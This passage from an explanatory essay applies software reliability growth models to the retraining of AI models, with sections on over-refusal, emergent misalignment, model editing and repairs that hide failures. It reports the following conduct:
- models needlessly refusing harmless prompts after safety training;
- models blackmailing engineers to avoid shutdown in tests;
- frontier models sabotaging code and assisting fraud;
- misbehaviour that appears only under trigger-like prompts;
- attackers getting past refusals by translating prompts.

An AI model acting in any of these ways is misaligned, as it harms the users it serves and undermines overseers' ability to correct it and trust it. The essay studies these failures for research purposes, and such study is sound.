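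Within those limits, a proof rules out the faults it covers, however rare they are, which testing cannot do. It applies only to the version that was proved, so a team would have to repeat it after every repair. If the proof excluded half of the faults that repairs add, α would halve. With p at 0.8 and α at 0.9, p − α would rise from −0.1 to 0.35, and the number of failures would be finite instead of growing without end.

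Proofs may soon cover more ordinary programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a checked proof of how an entire Linux program behaves on x86, the processor type in most PCs. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it would also expose any fault the compiler added.

### Faster detection with the same repairs

No published study appears to have measured p, α and b for the same AI system on the same program. Pan and colleagues' results give a rough p and a lower limit on α. The counts from Firefox and curl show how many faults scanners found, but b also depends on how many they missed.

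Two scanners could be used to estimate that. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 of the faults are found by both. The second scanner found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all faults, the total is about 100. The two scanners found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 are still unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because both scanners are likely to find the same easy faults.

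The effect of faster detection can still be calculated for assumed values. The table uses Zhang, Teng and Pham's model, in which a repair can fail, add faults or both. Its figures are illustrative and do not estimate the performance of any real agent. The program starts with 100 faults, p is 0.8, and a repair immediately follows each detection, whether by a failure or a scanner.

| α | p − α | Detection rate, b, per day | Detections by day 20 | Faults remaining on day 20 | Detections in the long run |
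|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 79 | 61 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 199 | 0.7 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 105 | 111 | No limit |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1,718 | 272 | No limit |

When α is 0.3, finding faults ten times as fast cuts the time until only one fault remains from 184 days to 18. The total is 200 at either speed because it depends on p − α, not b.

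Users still benefit from the faster search, because a scanner can find a fault before they do. Suppose the higher rate of 0.5 consists of 0.05 from users and 0.45 from an AI scanner. Users then encounter 20 of the 200 faults as failures, and the scanner finds the other 180.

When α is greater than p, faster detection makes faults accumulate faster. Their number doubles every 14 days instead of every 139. By day 20, users would have about 14 failures a day, compared with 5.5 under the slower search.

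Repairs may not keep up with the faults being found. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. In October, the curl project was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It was also getting many more code changes written with AI, of uneven quality, and it limited each contributor to two open submissions. Once a backlog has formed, as in Gokhale and colleagues' simulation, finding faults faster only adds to it.

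The faults that AI finds also differ from those that users report. Stenberg observes that they tend to be problems no user has ever run into. Repairing such a fault hardly lowers the failure rate, but the repair could add one that users meet often. If λ is the rate at which the old fault causes failures and λ′ is the average rate for new ones, a repair lowers the overall failure rate on average only if

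αλ′ < pλ.

Suppose the old fault would cause a failure once in 100,000 hours of use, a typical new one would cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, and p is 0.9. Repairs then raise the failure rate if they add more than about one fault per 110 repairs, even though the number of faults keeps falling. Programmers would soon notice and remove most of the new faults that cause frequent failures, so the rise could be temporary.

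This comparison does not apply to vulnerabilities, because attackers can run the same scanners to find rare ones.

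## Retraining AI models to remove observed failures

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, so when it gives a harmful answer, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of better answers. Some researchers correct a single fact by changing selected weights directly. Either kind of repair can fail or cause new failures, so, as with ordinary programs, it is unclear whether correcting one failure after another will ever produce a safe system.

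### The argument that patches never end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that correcting an observed failure may not prevent similar ones. His *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. If giving people heroin scores well, the programmers add a penalty for heroin. The AI's next best option is then likely to be another drug or trick with nearly the same effect, so the programmers need another penalty. People sometimes respond to a new law in the same way, by switching to a practice that barely complies.

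The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, so that whatever favoured the first bad action also favours similar ones. There must be too many similar actions to list, unlike in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square. And the AI must lack a complete account of what people value, since otherwise a single instruction to avoid low-value actions would cover every case. Yudkowsky doubted that a set of examples labelled as unwanted could replace such an account. Penalties that work today may also fail once the AI gains abilities that make new actions possible.

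*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses the same problem and includes the reply that people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that human science could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, and that the danger lies in having to succeed on the "first critical try".

The total number of failures therefore matters even if it is finite. If one failure in 1,000 is unrecoverable, a system that fails 200 times has about an 18% chance of at least one unrecoverable failure.

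### What growth models add

None of these sources uses a software reliability model, so applying one here is an untested analogy. In this analogy, a failure is a bad output, and a repair is a round of training or editing. The closest equivalent of a fault is a failure type, a tendency to give a certain kind of bad answer to a certain kind of prompt. The introduction rate α is then the expected number of new failure types per repair.

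Suppose the billing company's chatbot reveals other people's balances. Developers train it to refuse such requests, but it then also refuses customers who ask about their own balances, so the repair has removed one type of failure and added another.

α matters only when retraining itself creates a new tendency to fail, so Yudkowsky's endless variants need not involve it. The second drug was an option from the start, but the AI did not choose it while heroin scored higher. Similarly, even a perfect repair of one software fault can expose another that it was hiding. New abilities can also keep adding bad options however good the repairs are, which corresponds to the time-driven introduction rate γ.

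The analogy also needs adjusting because a repair in the software models removes at most one fault, whereas a round of training can remove many failure types. If a round removes R types on average and adds α, the number of types falls on average when R is greater than α. For example, a round that adds three types still reduces the total if it removes ten.

### Refusing harmless requests

The best-documented side effect of safety training is that models refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured this with matched pairs of prompts. They blanked out the harmful words in harmful requests and filled the blanks with harmless words to make a "twin" of each request. They then trained four models on a mixture of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions. In a second stage, they trained each model to prefer the better of two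 answers it had generated itself.

The table gives results before training, after the first stage and after the second. The test prompts covered up to 60 languages and came from a different source than the training prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless twins refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
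| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |

Olmo became much safer but refused far more harmless requests, while both Apertus models ended up better on both measures. All four models got worse at maths, possibly because of the general instructions in the training mixture. The refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The direction of a side effect can also depend on the test, since the first stage halved Olmo's refusals on another set of mostly harmless prompts, from 52.5% to 26.4%.

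Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Training a model to give response y to prompt x also changes how likely it is to give that response to another prompt, x′:

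change in P(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how similarly two prompts act on the model's weights. It was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and ordinary training barely changed it, so refusals spread from one group to the other.

The same equation explains why one repair can remove many failures. A refusal learned from one harmful prompt spreads to similar harmful prompts in the same way, so R and α both depend on which prompts the model treats as similar. Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, and they report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety.

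Differences between existing models also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely, while the rates for Airavata-7B were 40.7% and 11.7%. These models differ in much besides safety training, so the comparison cannot show how another round of training would affect any one model.

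### Misbehaviour that spreads

Bad training examples can affect behaviour far outside their own subject, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each training set had 6,000 examples. Training on bad advice in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the matching sets of good advice did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect to training on bad advice.

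Wrong examples could get into a repair's training data by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. With 5% bad examples, the model still passed their tests, but an internal feature associated with misbehaviour was more active.

Such accidents make an average α misleading. If one round of training in 100 adds 50 failure types and the rest add none, α is 0.5. About 60% of teams that ran 50 rounds would never see a bad round, and would conclude that their repairs were harmless.

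### Repairs that remove many failures at once

Emergent misalignment proved easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Retraining it on good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, though the model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

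One repair could correct many failures because they had a common cause. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes a mechanism shared by different types of harm. A developer who counted each bad answer as a separate fault would greatly overestimate the number of repairs needed.

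Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may make repairs even more general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which Anthropic's models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone reduced blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%.

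The training examples did not have to resemble the test. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. This is evidence that developers need not block each bad action separately. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never used blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 used it up to 96% of the time.

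A model that scores perfectly on one evaluation can still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These case studies do not show that earlier repairs caused the new failures, because the models might have behaved the same way before the repairs if anyone had tested them.

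In another experiment, Anthropic researchers first trained models on different written specifications of their values, then gave them identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then applied the values in its own specification to subjects such as art and transport. The effect of a repair therefore depends partly on what the model learned earlier, so a value of α measured on one model may not apply to another.

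Models can also learn to apply new principles given in a prompt. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains them to do this and reports fewer serious violations, including in finance and medicine, which the training did not cover.

### Damage from successive edits

Direct edits to a model's weights come closest to repairing one fault at a time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct language models' wrong answers to questions. Earlier research had reported success rates of about 96%, but its tests gave the edited model parts of the correct answer. Without that help, single edits to one model worked 38.5% of the time on average.

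After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%, and the models kept an average of 21% of their correct answers to unrelated questions. Later edits also undid earlier ones. One method, GRACE, preserved every unrelated answer but corrected only about 2% of the answers it was meant to fix. A low α therefore doesn't show that a repair method works, since a method that changes almost nothing also does little harm.

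The damage from repeated edits can start late. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. The model's general language abilities held up in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20. These abilities depend largely on a few dominant patterns in the weights, which the edits gradually distorted.

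Growth models with a constant α cannot describe a process in which later edits add more errors than earlier ones. In a hypothetical AI model with 1,000 wrong facts, each edit corrects its fact with probability 0.9, but α, the number of new errors per edit, rises linearly from zero to one over the first 1,000 edits and continues to rise at the same rate. Over the first 100 edits, α averages only 0.05. The number of wrong facts falls to 595 after 900 edits, then climbs back to 1,000 after 1,800. A developer who measured α early and assumed it was constant would keep editing long after edits had begun to add more errors than they removed.

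Better methods can prevent much of the damage. When edits avoided the dominant patterns, the models kept about 86% of their general performance on average after 10,000 edits. A standard method failed almost completely after 3,000. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead teaches new facts through stories and reasoning questions, and reports only a modest loss of earlier facts over five batches.

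Tests of unrelated knowledge can miss damage to other abilities because, according to *Moir* (2026), they usually draw their questions from the same kind of facts as the edits. Other research found that successive edits reduced mathematical problem-solving to zero and made models much worse at writing valid code. Companies usually correct a model's behaviour by further training rather than by such edits, so these results are better evidence about the risk of many narrow repairs than about the safety of current commercial models.

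### Repairs that hide a failure

A repair can also make a failure harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, the model seemed almost completely repaired. When they asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on, it misbehaved about ten times as often, in 0.41% of answers. That is only around ten answers out of 2,400, but GPT-4o without this training gave no such answers.

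Mixing good and bad data had a larger effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave bad answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22% of the time when asked for Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes. The model never gave misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

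The first of these repairs was only partly successful, because it made bad answers to prompts for code less frequent but did not eliminate them. In a growth model, it would still count as an almost complete success, because the observed failures had practically stopped.

Editing a fact in a model can also suppress the original without erasing it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single mask that, when applied to parts of an edited network, recovered the original facts for more than 80% of the edits used to develop the mask and 70% of other edits.

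### Where the analogy breaks down

There is no natural unit for counting types of failure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds of misbehaviour and points out that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can fail in entirely different ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that narrow training affected answers to some questions more than others.

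Whether a repair seems to help can depend on how finely someone divides the failures. Suppose a round of training removes three kinds of harmful answer but makes the model refuse harmless questions in 44 languages. If the refusals count as one failure type, the total number of types falls by two. If each language counts separately, it rises by 41. Software engineers can also disagree about what counts as one fault, but they can point to the code that needs to change.

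The growth models also assume that faults cause failures independently and at constant rates between repairs. But a round of training can shift the probability of every answer, including answers to untested prompts. A failure type may become rarer without disappearing, and a later round may make it common again. The number of failure types is then less informative than how often each one occurs.

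People also change their prompts, and attackers look for ones that still work. Neuwinger and colleagues found that one version of Olmo answered none of 200 harmful requests in English but 13.7% of translated versions. An attacker who switches languages after a refusal does the search that Yudkowsky attributed to the AI. A model could therefore face an endless series of near variants even if it pursues no goal of its own. Safety training can reduce this risk. Neuwinger and colleagues' training helped in languages missing from its data about as much as in the languages it covered.

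### What survives

The formulas for total failures, remaining faults and release dates do not carry over to retrained models because they require countable faults, repairs of roughly constant quality and stable use. It is still generally true that failures become rarer in the long run only if repairs and other changes remove more of them than they add. Yudkowsky's argument gives reasons to doubt that narrow repairs will meet this condition, but it does not prove that retraining cannot. In the experiments, some repairs fixed many failures at once and others ruined the model.

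As in software, failure counts alone cannot determine α, but developers can rerun the failing prompts on both the earlier model and the retrained one. Because a model's answers vary, developers need to repeat each prompt many times. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a test of 1,000 answers would miss the problem only about 2% of the time, assuming the testers have thought of the right kind of prompt.

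Developers can also avoid counting faults by estimating how much harm a repair prevents and causes. Among requests like those in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, let h be the share that is harmful, and let w be how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Olmo's two stages of training lowered harmful answers by 18.6 percentage points and raised needless refusals by 17.1. Leaving aside the loss in maths, the training helped if

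18.6 × w × h > 17.1 × (1 − h).

If a harmful answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, at least 48% of such requests must be harmful for the training to be worthwhile. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad, 8.4% is enough. Both Apertus models gave harmful answers and needless refusals less often after the training, so by this measure it helped them whatever the values of h and w.
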